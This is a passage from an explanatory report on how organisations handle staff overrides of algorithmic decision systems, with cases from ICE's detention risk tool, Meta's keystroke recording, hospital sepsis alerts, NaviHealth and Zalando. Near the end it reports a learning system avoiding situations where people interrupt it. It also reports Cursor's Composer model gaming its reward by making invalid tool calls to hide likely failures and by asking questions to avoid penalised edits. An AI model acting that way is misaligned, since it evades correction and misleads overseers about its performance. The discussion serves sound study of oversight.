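| Comparison system | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| Proposed system, range over its settings | 5.5–7.6% | 9.5–10.5% |

When there were few changes, gradually transferring authority did not improve on the comparison system. When there were many, it clearly helped, and the model also decided fewer tickets on its own (26 to 36 percent, compared with 60 percent). Giving older records less weight reduced errors on questions whose answers had changed but increased them on the rest. At the lower rate of change, this did more harm than good because far more questions had answers that stayed the same.

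Stored records let a deployer find the precedent behind a bad answer, which is much harder once a model has been retrained on that precedent. But the records contain only the question and the decision, not the reason. If a clerk grants an exception because of something she learned on the phone, the system could apply the same exception to a similar case where that fact is absent.

The agreement rate measures how often the system matches people's decisions, which may be wrong. Early decisions have particular influence, so Mazzoni and Failla had the always-correct chief executive answer every ticket in the first quarter and the first 100 in each later quarter, but real organisations have no one who is always correct. The simulated users also accepted the system's suggestion whenever another model classified it as correct, while real staff would sometimes reject a good suggestion or accept a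 bad one.

Another weakness is that once the system makes its own decisions, it stores them as precedents too, and its agreement rate falls only if someone flags a mistake. If staff stop checking, errors therefore accumulate in the records without lowering the rate. Mazzoni and Failla say the rate can justify continued autonomy only with periodic review.

### Why a lower override rate proves little

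A developer might combine good results and few overrides in a single objective, and have the system minimise

*L* = *T* + λ*P*

*T* is the task loss, here the share of final decisions that are wrong. *P* is the probability that staff override a recommendation, and λ is the weight given to avoiding overrides. *P* falls in the same way whether the deployer responds to deviations, co-opts them or suppresses them. This is a weakness in a formula that otherwise looks reasonable, since overrides take time and often reveal faults.

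Take an invented system that makes 1,000 recommendations. Staff override 200 of them, of which 120 are wrong and 80 are right. They also accept 50 wrong ones without noticing. Assume that overriding a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision and overriding a right one always leads to a wrong decision. There are then 130 final errors: the 80 mistaken overrides and the 50 that staff missed. The deployer can halve the override rate in three ways:

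- **Respond.** It finds the causes and repairs 100 of the faults that staff had overridden, along with 40 that they had missed.
- **Co-opt.** It has the system copy half of the overrides, in the same proportion of good and bad. The system adopts 60 corrections and 40 mistakes.
- **Suppress.** It requires a long form for each override. Staff make half as many, again in proportion, so they let through 60 wrong recommendations that they used to correct, but also accept 40 right ones that they used to reject.

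| | Before | Respond | Co-opt | Suppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that staff override | 120 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Right recommendations that staff override | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff accept | 50 | 10 | 90 | 110 |
| Final errors | 130 | 90 | 130 | 150 |
| Override rate | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If λ is 0.5, *L* starts at 0.23 and falls to 0.14 after the repair, 0.18 after the copying and 0.20 after the form. The repair scores best, but all three changes count as progress under this objective, even though the form causes 20 extra errors. The form scores better than no change whenever λ is above 0.2, because it raises the error rate by 0.02 and lowers the override rate by 0.10.

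A smaller λ would avoid this if the deployer could measure *T*, but it usually can't, because nobody checks most of the recommendations that staff accept. If the deployer counts every accepted recommendation as correct and every override as a system error, *T* equals the override rate, and the three changes get identical scores.

Copying also makes the software look more accurate. The number of wrong recommendations, accepted or not, drops from 170 to 150, but the final decisions are no better. The system now gets 60 decisions right that staff used to correct, and it makes 40 mistakes that staff used to make by overriding it. The only gain is the time staff save by not having to make those 100 overrides.

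The repair reduces final errors only by fixing the 40 faults that staff had missed. Staff were already correcting the other 100, so repairing those saves work but doesn't change the final decisions. A deployer that understands why staff overrode the system can fix cases where nobody noticed the fault, as a hospital team did when it added carvedilol to an alert's list. A learning model may also extend a correction to similar cases, but if it can't tell good overrides from bad ones, it will extend the 80 mistakes too.

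However, some deployers have reasons to discourage overrides. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, reports that, according to internal Amazon documents, the company could not measure the accuracy of its staffing software while managers kept changing the results. Amazon disputes the story's premise. The concern has some merit, because once managers change a plan, the company can see how well their version worked, but not how well the software's would have. But enforcing the software's plan would also remove the managers' corrections.

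Xie and colleagues advise hospitals to monitor the reasons for overrides and what happens to patients afterwards, instead of relying on a single override rate. In the invented case, the deployer could identify the repair by reviewing the remaining overrides, because only 20 percent of them would be justified, compared with 60 percent after copying or adding the form. To distinguish the copying from the form, the deployer would have to check a fairly large sample of accepted recommendations, because the error rates would be close, at 10 percent after the copying and 12 percent after the form.

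The override rate can also fall without any update. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) warns that people who use an algorithm repeatedly may start to agree with it whether or not it is right, or may become annoyed and ignore even its good advice. If the staff in the example gradually stopped checking and made half as many overrides, in the same proportion as before, the override rate would be 10 percent and there would be 150 errors, the same as with the form.

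## When a system absorbs what staff do

Once staff's overrides shape a system, the organisation may build staff preferences into it without checking whether those preferences are sound. It may also take staff's know-how and use it for purposes they had no part in choosing. Both are forms of co-optation, but the first tends to harm mainly the people the system makes decisions about, and the second mainly the staff.

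### How the US immigration tool scored people

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people while the authorities decide whether to deport them. The law requires it to detain some groups. ICE may release other people, sometimes on bond, which is money they forfeit if they fail to appear. It may detain these people only if they might flee or endanger others.

In 2012, ICE introduced the Risk Classification Assessment, partly to make these decisions more consistent across its 24 field offices. By the end of January 2013, ICE was using the tool nationwide, for 350,000 to 450,000 people a year. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the tool's rules from more than 1,700 pages of documents they obtained after suing the government.

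The tool added up points and used no machine learning. In the first version, a recent conviction added 2 to 7 points to a person's public safety score, depending on the crime. A charge of drunk driving or domestic violence added 7 points, even without a conviction. A total of up to 4 points meant low risk, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high. The flight risk score rose by 2 points if the person had no stable address and fell by 2 if they had a spouse or child who was a US citizen. A total of −5 or below meant low risk, and 2 or above meant high risk.

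For most people whom ICE was free to release, the two risk levels together determined the recommendation:

| | Low public safety risk | Medium public safety risk | High public safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flight risk | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
| Medium flight risk | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
| High flight risk | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible |

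An officer recorded whether he agreed with the recommendation, and a supervisor made the final decision. Supervisors had to give a written reason for overriding a recommendation. When the result was "supervisor decides", there was no recommendation to override, so the supervisor did not have to give a written reason.

### How overrides changed the scoring

In February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the tool's recommendations. The most common cause was expedited removal, a fast form of deportation without a court hearing. The law requires ICE to detain people in this procedure, but the tool was recommending bond for them. ICE corrected the tool within months. The correction was close to a true response, because the overrides had exposed a missing legal rule that anyone could look up.

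The next most common cause was drunk driving. In about 30 percent of cases involving it, the recommendation allowed bond but supervisors chose detention without bond. Some field offices never offered bond to people with a drunk-driving record, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. These overrides reflected local custom at least as much as any fact about the person. Evans and Koulish criticise ICE for planning to adjust the scores, if necessary, rather than asking the offices to bring their customs into line with the risk assessment.

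ICE made its first major revision to the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) in January 2014. In a memo, it told field offices that the changes would bring the tool closer to ICE's priorities and to the decisions staff were actually making. ICE expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations."

Under the first version, a man with strong family ties whose only offence was possessing cocaine three years earlier would have scored 2 points for the conviction. That made him a low risk to public safety, so the tool recommended release. The revision doubled the points for this offence to 4 and lowered the limit for low risk from 4 to 3. He was now a medium risk, and the tool left the decision to the supervisor. If a supervisor detained him in 2013, the log showed an override and the reason for it. A year later, the log showed neither for the same decision,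 because there was no recommendation to override.

Some of the changes made release more likely. Petty theft and illegal re-entry now added fewer points, and family ties counted for more. The tool also began to recommend release for people with a low public safety risk and a medium flight risk. A system changed to match what staff do can become more lenient in some cases and harsher in others.

The harsher scores for criminal records are an example of co-optation because, as Evans and Koulish found, ICE based them on supervisors' decisions to detain people with those records, rather than on evidence that people rated low-risk had committed new crimes after their release. The researchers also requested any data that supported the choice of risk factors and their weights, but received none. ICE may have had other evidence that it did not release, but the memo's stated aim fits the researchers'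 account.

Later revisions had more to do with politics. In February 2015, ICE aligned the tool with the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities. The tool now added 14 flight-risk points for anyone who had entered the country without permission after 1 January 2014, which was enough to make most of them high-risk whatever their family ties. It also stopped recommending bond for anyone. In 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release.

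### What officers' dissent shows

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, a period in which ICE used 19 versions of the tool. They measured "dissent", a term that covers officers' written objections but refers chiefly to supervisors' overrides. Staff dissented much more often when the tool rated someone a low risk to public safety:

| | Version 2.3 (2012–2013) | Version 6.3 (2015–2016) |
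|---|---|---|
| Dissent from low-risk ratings | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| Dissent from high-risk ratings | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Part of the gap explained by recorded factors | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| Unexplained part | 4.7 | 9.9 |

The last two rows come from an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the difference between two groups' averages into two parts. One part reflects differences in recorded factors, which here include flight risk, the office's caseload and the number of days between the case and the nearest presidential election. The other part, which Koulish and Calvo call "punitive bias", reflects differences in how staff reacted to cases with the same recorded factors.

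The name implies more than the method can show. The unexplained part includes the effect of anything the model left out, which may include good reasons for detention. ICE acknowledged that the tool did not consider several relevant facts, such as threats to national security. Fear of blame could also produce the same pattern, because an officer may have to answer for releasing someone who then commits a crime, while few people will notice an unnecessary detention. Koulish and Calvo themselves suggest that such incentives could make officers more punitive.

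The timing of the dissent is better evidence that staff responded to more than the facts of each case. While version 6.3 was in use, officers' overall dissent rate rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached. On 26 September 2016, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. In the 44 days around the endorsement, officers dissented in 26 percent of low-risk cases. The rate was 43.5 percent on the day after the announcement and 53.1 percent the day after that.

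Two days is a short period, though, and the mix of people entering the system changed during 2016. The paper's figures for this episode are also hard to reconcile, because its statistical model estimates dissent from low-risk ratings at only 7.4 percent over the same weeks.

The records show that staff disagreed most with lenient ratings, and that ICE then changed the scoring to reduce disagreement. They do not reveal individual officers' motives or how often the officers were right. Measuring how often they were right would require knowing what detained people would have done if released, which is also missing from studies of bail.

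### The end of release recommendations

*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) examined about 33,400 cases from the New York field office between 2013 and 2019. In February 2017, the new administration told officers in memoranda to treat all immigration violations alike. Over the next three months, supervisors' override rate for people with a low public safety risk rose from about 15 percent to almost 40 percent. In June, a new version of the tool stopped recommending release, and the override rate quickly fell.

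Koulish and Evans say the officers trained the algorithm through their overrides. But the memoranda may explain both the overrides and the change to the tool. Supervisors may have overridden the tool to follow the new policy, and ICE may then have changed the tool to match that policy. In that case, the overrides would show what supervisors had been told to do but little about their own judgment. Under either explanation, the fall in overrides is not evidence that the tool had become better at assessing risk.

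In February 2020, a detained man sued ICE, alleging that its New York office had been denying release to nearly everyone since mid-2017. An expert for the plaintiffs found that, among people whom the tool had rated low on both kinds of risk, ICE released or set bond for 409 of 874 (47 percent) before 6 June 2017 and 12 of 322 (4 percent) after that date. ICE denied having such a policy, saying that officers considered each case individually and that most of the people it arrested had a criminal conviction or pending charges. These reasons seem a weak explanation for such a steep fall among people whom ICE's tool had rated low-risk.

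In *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Hellerstein (2020) found a "clear and substantial likelihood" that the plaintiffs could prove the policy existed. He barred the New York office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. The ruling was preliminary and concerned the office's alleged policy, and the changes to the tool appear in it only as part of the plaintiffs' case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, the government withdrew its appeal in October 2020, and the two sides held settlement talks in 2021.

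### What this means for automatic retraining

People revised ICE's tool, and outsiders learned from their memo what they had changed. An algorithm trained on supervisors' final decisions could make similar changes without anyone choosing them or writing down why.

Retraining a tool on staff decisions could also strengthen a preference with each update. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 people with similar records, and supervisors detain 60 of them. A model retrained to predict these decisions will recommend detention for people with such records. The supervisors would still prefer to release 40 of the next 100, but if they follow the new recommendation in half of those cases, they will detain 80. At the next update, the data will show stronger agreement on detention, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

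Automatic retraining would follow staff more closely than ICE's designers did in some cases but not others. If supervisors override a recommendation in 30 percent of similar cases, a model that predicts their most common decision will keep the recommendation. But if the model's data also shows which office handles each case, it can learn that one office refuses bond to drunk drivers and another sets it at $25,000. It would then reproduce the local differences that ICE had wanted the tool to reduce.

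A safer approach is to train the model to predict whether people miss hearings or commit crimes after release. Officials can then decide openly how much risk justifies detention. Evans and Koulish's main complaint about the 2015 revision was that it made a change in policy look like a change in someone's dangerousness, and this approach avoids that. The model would still have no outcomes for the people ICE detained.

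Copying staff is also less risky when there is an independent measure of success. Alibaba's packing software anticipated what packers would do, but the company could check whether packing became faster. Nothing in the documents that Evans and Koulish obtained suggests that ICE made a comparable check.

### Recording how employees work

A system can also be built to copy staff. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would record how its US employees use their computers, according to Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Its software captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a set list of work applications and websites. Meta wants to use the data to train AI agents, which still had trouble with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Meta told employees in an internal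 memo that they could help just by doing their daily work.

In another memo, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it (Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*). A Meta spokesperson said the company would not use the data for performance reviews and had protections for sensitive content (The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*). Critics called the programme workplace surveillance under another name (The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements*).

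Recordings like these will presumably include workarounds. Suppose an employee copies figures from one program into another by hand because the link between them is broken. The recording shows what she typed but not why. An agent trained on it may learn to copy the figures too, and do it so quickly that nobody repairs the link.

LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes Meta's argument for the programme, which is that agents meant to help people with everyday computer tasks need real examples of how people do them. Written procedures would be a poor substitute, since they describe work as someone imagined it. Employers can also argue that a skill known to one person helps few colleagues and is lost when she leaves. If an agent learns it, everyone can benefit, and staff may be able to hand over tedious tasks. Recording takes none of their time, unlike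 reporting a problem. The employer also pays for the work and usually owns the computers.

Workers can reply that they agreed to do a job, not to train a system that may do it in their place. Even if the company asks for consent, someone who needs the job is not entirely free to refuse. She is also unlikely to get credit for a good method once a model has learned from thousands of people.

Staff may also lose bargaining power. An employee who knows how to get a badly designed system to work is hard to replace, which gives her some influence over her pay and conditions. That influence shrinks when software can do the same. Meta's recording began shortly before reports of layoffs at the company, according to TechRadar's *‘Simply by doing their daily work’*. The timing gave employees reason to worry, though it doesn't show that one caused the other. The recordings are unlikely to have replaced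 anyone so soon.

A company can also use what its staff know to raise their targets. Suppose warehouse pickers average 200 items an hour on the software's routes, but 230 when they use a trick that avoids wasted trips. The company studies their scans and builds better routes into the software. If the target stays at 200, the pickers' work becomes easier. If it rises to 230 for the same pay, the company gets the whole benefit of their idea, and the pickers lose the slack it gave them. The routes improve in both cases, so the improvement alone does not show whether the company treated the pickers fairly.

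Staff who expect this outcome have good reason to hide what they know. The factory workers in Bernstein's study hid better methods mainly because explaining the methods was difficult and could get the workers into trouble. Fear of losing a job is probably a stronger motive. An employee being recorded could follow the official procedure in the listed applications and keep her shortcuts to herself, so the agent would learn the slower method. This prediction is based on factory workers, and workers at Meta may behave differently.

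### Telling co-optation from a response

The best evidence that a deployer has responded to a deviation is that it identified a reason for the deviation and checked that reason against something other than staff's behaviour. This was a legal rule in the case of expedited removal, and the patient's record when hospital staff complained that a patient was already taking carvedilol. A count of overrides can't serve as this check because it only records what staff did.

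When no rule or record shows whether staff were right to override a system, later outcomes may help. ICE could have tested its 2014 revision on people whom supervisors had released under the old scoring and whose rating rose from low to medium risk under the new one. If, say, 4 percent of them had committed a serious crime after release, the same rate as among people who stayed in the low-risk group, the higher rating would have had little justification. A rate of 12 percent would have suggested that supervisors had noticed a real danger. Supervisors may have released only the safest people with such records, so a low rate would not fully settle the question, but the comparison would have been better evidence than the overrides alone.

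Cases that staff did not override can also help show whether a revision fixed the system, because a real repair often corrects faults that staff missed. If the revision changes only the cases that staff used to override, and independent checks find no fewer errors overall, the system has probably just copied the overrides.

It also matters who had a say and who benefited. When a company records staff's know-how, the evidence includes whether staff could see and refuse the recording, and what happened afterwards to targets, pay and the number of jobs. An agreement to share the gains would count against co-optation, even if the software ends up doing much of the work. A promise not to use recordings in performance reviews protects individuals from one kind of harm, but the company could still raise everyone's target.

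Staff's approval of a system is not enough when the system makes decisions about other people. ICE's supervisors had a lot of influence over the tool, and many of them probably welcomed the 2014 changes. The people they detained had no influence over it, and ICE did not tell them what it had recommended.

At Meta, one sign would be how the company responds to the difficulties it records. If many employees struggle with the same dropdown menu, Meta could find out why and redesign it, which would help both employees and agents. If it only trains an agent to click through the menu, it will have learned from its employees' workaround without fixing the problem.

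## When overriding is made harder

A deployer can reduce overrides without repairing the system or copying what staff do, by making it harder for staff to disagree with the system. Organisations require staff to justify each override or get it approved, set targets that leave no room for overrides, punish staff for overriding, or remove the function altogether. These measures often hide faults, but some also prevent bad decisions.

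### Written reasons and reviews

ICE supervisors had to write down a reason for overriding the risk tool, and Allegheny call screeners needed a supervisor's approval to turn down a mandatory case. Neither requirement sounds severe, and there is little direct evidence of how many overrides such rules deter.

A study of a Dutch benefits tool raises the question but does not settle it. Caseworkers in one city use Avola, a program that applies rules written from the legislation, to help decide who is eligible for welfare. The city's public register of algorithms states that Avola only advises and that the caseworker decides. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions of the tool with four city employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations.

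One of the eight, a legal adviser, objected that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. The adviser suggested that they might be short of time, have to write a report whenever they disagreed with Avola, and know that quality-assurance staff would check whether the disagreement was justified. This was speculation, and the researchers did not interview any caseworkers, so the study does not establish that caseworkers feel this pressure.

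The harm the researchers describe is also hypothetical, and they report no real case of it. They used a safety engineering method that looks for ways a system could fail. In their scenario, a government database holds out-of-date information about a claimant, Avola gives the wrong result, and the caseworker accepts it because she believes the software simply implements the law.

Their finding about the city's records is firmer. In its assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights, the city said it did not track error metrics and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without counting errors, the city cannot tell whether caseworkers accept Avola's results because the results are right or because disagreeing takes too long.

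Suppose a caseworker handles 30 cases a day and suspects a mistake in six of them. If she must write a report each time she disagrees with the system, and each report takes 20 minutes, acting on all six suspicions adds two hours to her day. She will probably write reports only for the cases where she is surest, which prevents some weak overrides. But because the extra work benefits the claimant rather than her, she may also drop a well-founded objection on a busy afternoon. The long form in the earlier 1,000-case example had both effects, and it prevented more justified overrides than mistaken ones.

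### Fear of discipline

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure it was wrong because the algorithm did not allow for his leukaemia. She said she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was mistaken, according to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal report. She drew blood for a test despite the risk of exposing the patient to infection, and the result was negative.

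The medical center disputed her account of the rules, saying that its sepsis protocol was recommended, not required, and that nurses faced no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care". It also told nurses who disagreed with an alert to use their judgment and contact the doctor, which a nurse could easily take as a requirement to get permission. A nurse who expects punishment will act as if the stricter rule existed, whatever the written policy.

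A sepsis alert appeared for a patient who had just arrived at an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse there, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared that a large volume of fluid would end up in her lungs.

In both Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* and an earlier Euronews article, *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), a supervisor told Hart to follow the protocol, and the treatment changed only after a doctor stepped in. Scientific American reports that Hart refused, and that a doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine to raise the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid. Euronews reports that she received a slow infusion of fluids instead. Neither article reports that the hospital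 disciplined Hart. The hospital would not discuss the case, but said that AI supports its staff's judgment and does not replace it.

The alert itself left Hart free to disagree, but under the protocol it became an order, which the charge nurse enforced. A hospital that examined only the software might find a working override button and miss the pressure on staff not to use it.

In a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests, according to Becker's. Of this group, which would be about 250 people, 17 percent said they were allowed to override the algorithm, 31 percent said they were not, and 34 percent said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor.

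These figures may not be typical of American hospitals. The union campaigns for protection from discipline when nurses disregard automated advice, and nurses with a complaint may have been more likely to answer. The questions also measured what nurses believed they were allowed to do, which may differ from hospital policy, as it apparently did at UC Davis. But nurses' beliefs probably matter more than the policy in predicting whether they will speak up.

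Lawmakers have proposed protecting staff who override these systems. California's AB 2575 would have barred employers from retaliating against care workers solely for overriding a decision support system or for relying on one, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Protecting only overrides would have given staff a reason to reject advice whenever they were unsure. GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *AB 2575*, listed the bill as vetoed on 1 October 2026. In Congress, two senators introduced the *Right to Override Act* (2025). According to Senator Markey's office, it would also require health facilities and health plans to give people a way to override AI decisions.

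### Targets that leave no room

A company can allow overrides in principle and still set a target that staff can meet only by following the system. The best-documented example is NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that managed post-hospital care for patients in private Medicare plans. Its algorithm predicted how long each patient would need to stay in a nursing home. According to KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines*, staff treated the prediction as a first guess before UnitedHealth bought the company.

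An investigation by the news outlet STAT found that this later changed. NaviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and employees faced dismissal if they did not follow the predictions closely, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. In a statement quoted in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, NaviHealth said that it did not use the algorithm to make coverage decisions and that the predictions "are estimates only".

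Suppose an employee oversees 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total. A 1 percent margin gives her ten extra days. If one patient falls and needs another two weeks, she misses the target unless she sends someone else home early. She may be free to override the prediction for any single patient, but the target can still prevent her from doing so for the patients who need it.

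Such a target also makes the company's records unreliable as evidence of the algorithm's accuracy. If staff end each stay close to the predicted day, the predictions will appear accurate to within about 1 percent. A model retrained on these records would learn how long the company had paid for care but little about how long patients needed it. It is not publicly known whether NaviHealth retrained its model this way.

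### Removing the override

Some systems give staff no way to change the result. In 2024, the union National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 nurses. Among those whose workplaces used scores to predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40 percent said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgment. Where devices assessed things like pain or wounds from images and sound, 29 percent said they could not change the assessment. This survey calls for the same caution as the union's other one.

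A nurse who can't edit a patient's risk score may still be free to ignore a low score and check the patient every hour. The hospital also has a good reason to keep the score fixed, because it can compare the software's prediction with the nurse's only if it stores the two separately. But if the score determines how many nurses a ward gets, or when a patient goes home, a nurse who can't change it or record an objection has lost her say in the decision.

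Removing the override function also ends the record of staff disagreement. The override rate drops to zero on the day of the change, and staff who still disagree with the system have to work around it. For example, a nurse who cannot correct a pain score might enter a different symptom that raises it. The hospital would then have a false symptom on record and no sign that the nurse disagreed with the score.

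### When blocking overrides pays

There are good arguments for limiting overrides. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues would have done better by following the algorithm. Consistency also matters, since two claimants with the same income should not get different benefits because one caseworker is more generous. Requiring caseworkers to explain overrides in writing can help a claimant challenge one that went against him. A sepsis protocol is meant to work even when the nurse is tired or new, so a hospital can't let everyone set it aside on a hunch.

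Experiments on price setting show that blocking overrides can work, and that how well this works depends on which ones are blocked. Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, uses an algorithm to set the discount on each product in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends closely, can lower the price but not raise it. They have to choose one discount for all countries, which saves work but ignores differences in demand. Their changes affected about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent of revenue.

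Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two field experiments there. To limit the commercial risk of the first, they predicted the profit margin under each manager's price and under the algorithm's. They ranked the managers' changes by the difference and used only the worse half, which covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. They then randomly divided groups of similar products between two conditions. In one, the managers' prices took effect as usual, and in the other, the company kept the algorithm's. The experiment lasted 15 days, and the managers did not know about it.

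The second experiment ran for 13 days and covered the whole range of about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time the company blocked every change in the treatment group, however promising it looked.

| Effect of blocking managers' changes | First experiment (worse half of changes) | Second experiment (all changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Number of sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
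| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The figures for the second experiment cover only products whose prices managers had changed. Blocking the better half of these changes reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, but that result was not statistically significant. The managers' knowledge therefore had some value, which a rule blocking all their changes would have lost.

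The 237 percent is a poor measure of how much money Zalando gained. It compares the gain with the profit or loss that the researchers would have expected without blocking. Under the managers' prices, one half of the products in the first experiment apparently made a profit while the other half made a loss, so the combined figure was probably small.

Two weeks is also a short time in fashion. Blocking left far more clothes unsold, and the company may have had to sell some of them later at a deep discount. A permanent rule would probably also change the managers' behaviour once they noticed the company was ignoring many of their prices. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando, though they reported the disappointing second result as well as the first.

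The ranking relies on forecasts, so if they miss a new trend, the rule may block the manager who spotted it. The experiments suggest that the ranking is right often enough to be useful, and at most the same can be said of the supermarket rule that would have blocked cuts after a stockout. An employee blocked by either rule may still have been right in a particular case.

Still, Zalando's method has an advantage over forms and threats. Managers kept proposing prices, so the company could record what they wanted and test whether they were right. A deployer that discourages people from objecting never collects that evidence. Zalando could also have addressed one cause of the bad changes by letting managers set different discounts in different countries, although that would have given them more work.

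Profit made this easier to judge. A benefits office has no single figure that shows whether its caseworkers' overrides were right, so it would have much more trouble deciding which ones to block.

### How a system could learn to avoid overrides

In all these cases, people decided to limit overrides, but a learning system might limit them without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually favours the actions that bring more of it. If interventions lower the reward, the program can get more reward by avoiding situations where people intervene.

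*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The outdoor job therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person intervened only to keep it dry.

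Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of each action in each situation. After each action, they move its estimated value towards the reward received plus γ times the estimated value of a next action, where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value, while Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, even if a person forced it.

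Suppose that γ is 0.9, that each job ends after one box, and that going through the door earns nothing in itself. Q-learning uses the value of the best action outside, which is carrying a box and is worth 1, so it values going out at 0.9 even if the person then stops the robot. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, so it values the trip at 0.9 on a dry day and 0 on a wet day, when the person stops the robot, for an average of 0.45. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

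Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if it ends up learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. Sarsa does not, but having it learn from the action it would have chosen itself, instead of the forced one, fixes this. The proofs cover long-run behaviour in simple environments where the system keeps trying every action. They also require that the stop button sometimes fails at first, because constant interruptions could prevent the system from learning what it would otherwise have achieved.

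A system can obey every command to stop and still learn to avoid situations where people give one. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the same distinction between being interruptible and being safely interruptible, and extends safe interruptibility to several agents. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method could be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient methods, which directly make well-rewarded actions more likely, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification, though a simple change can sometimes fix them.

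The result fits workplaces imperfectly because it assumes that the reward is already correct. The rain has no bearing on whether carrying boxes is a good idea, so the robot should ignore the interruption. But when a doctor rejects an alert because the patient already takes the drug, a system that ignored her would keep making the mistake. A deployer therefore has to separate overrides that reveal a fault from those that don't, such as a nurse postponing a task because the ward is busy, rather than just make its system indifferent to all of them.

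### A coding assistant that avoided bad marks

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has described what happened when it trained models on users' live reactions. Its Tab model suggests the next change to a program as the user types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

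0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model's best policy is therefore to show no suggestion when *p* is below 25 percent. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of use, people accepted about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all of the drop was in suggestions they would have rejected.

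This was the intended result, and a sensible one, since an unwanted suggestion interrupts a programmer and a missing one does little harm. Using the same reward for drug warnings would be dangerous, because a doctor may reject a warning 90 percent of the time and still need to see it the other 10 percent.

Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, learned to avoid negative rewards in ways its developers had not intended. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they turn users' responses into rewards and can release a new version as often as every five hours. The model calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. The developers originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. The developers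 fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, so no single conversation would have looked wrong. The developers noticed because they were monitoring how often the model edited code and saw the rate falling. They changed the reward function to stop the decline.

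Neither behaviour requires the model to understand that it is avoiding criticism. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026), a commentary on Cursor's account, explains that discarded failures produced no negative signal and training favoured the path with the least penalty.

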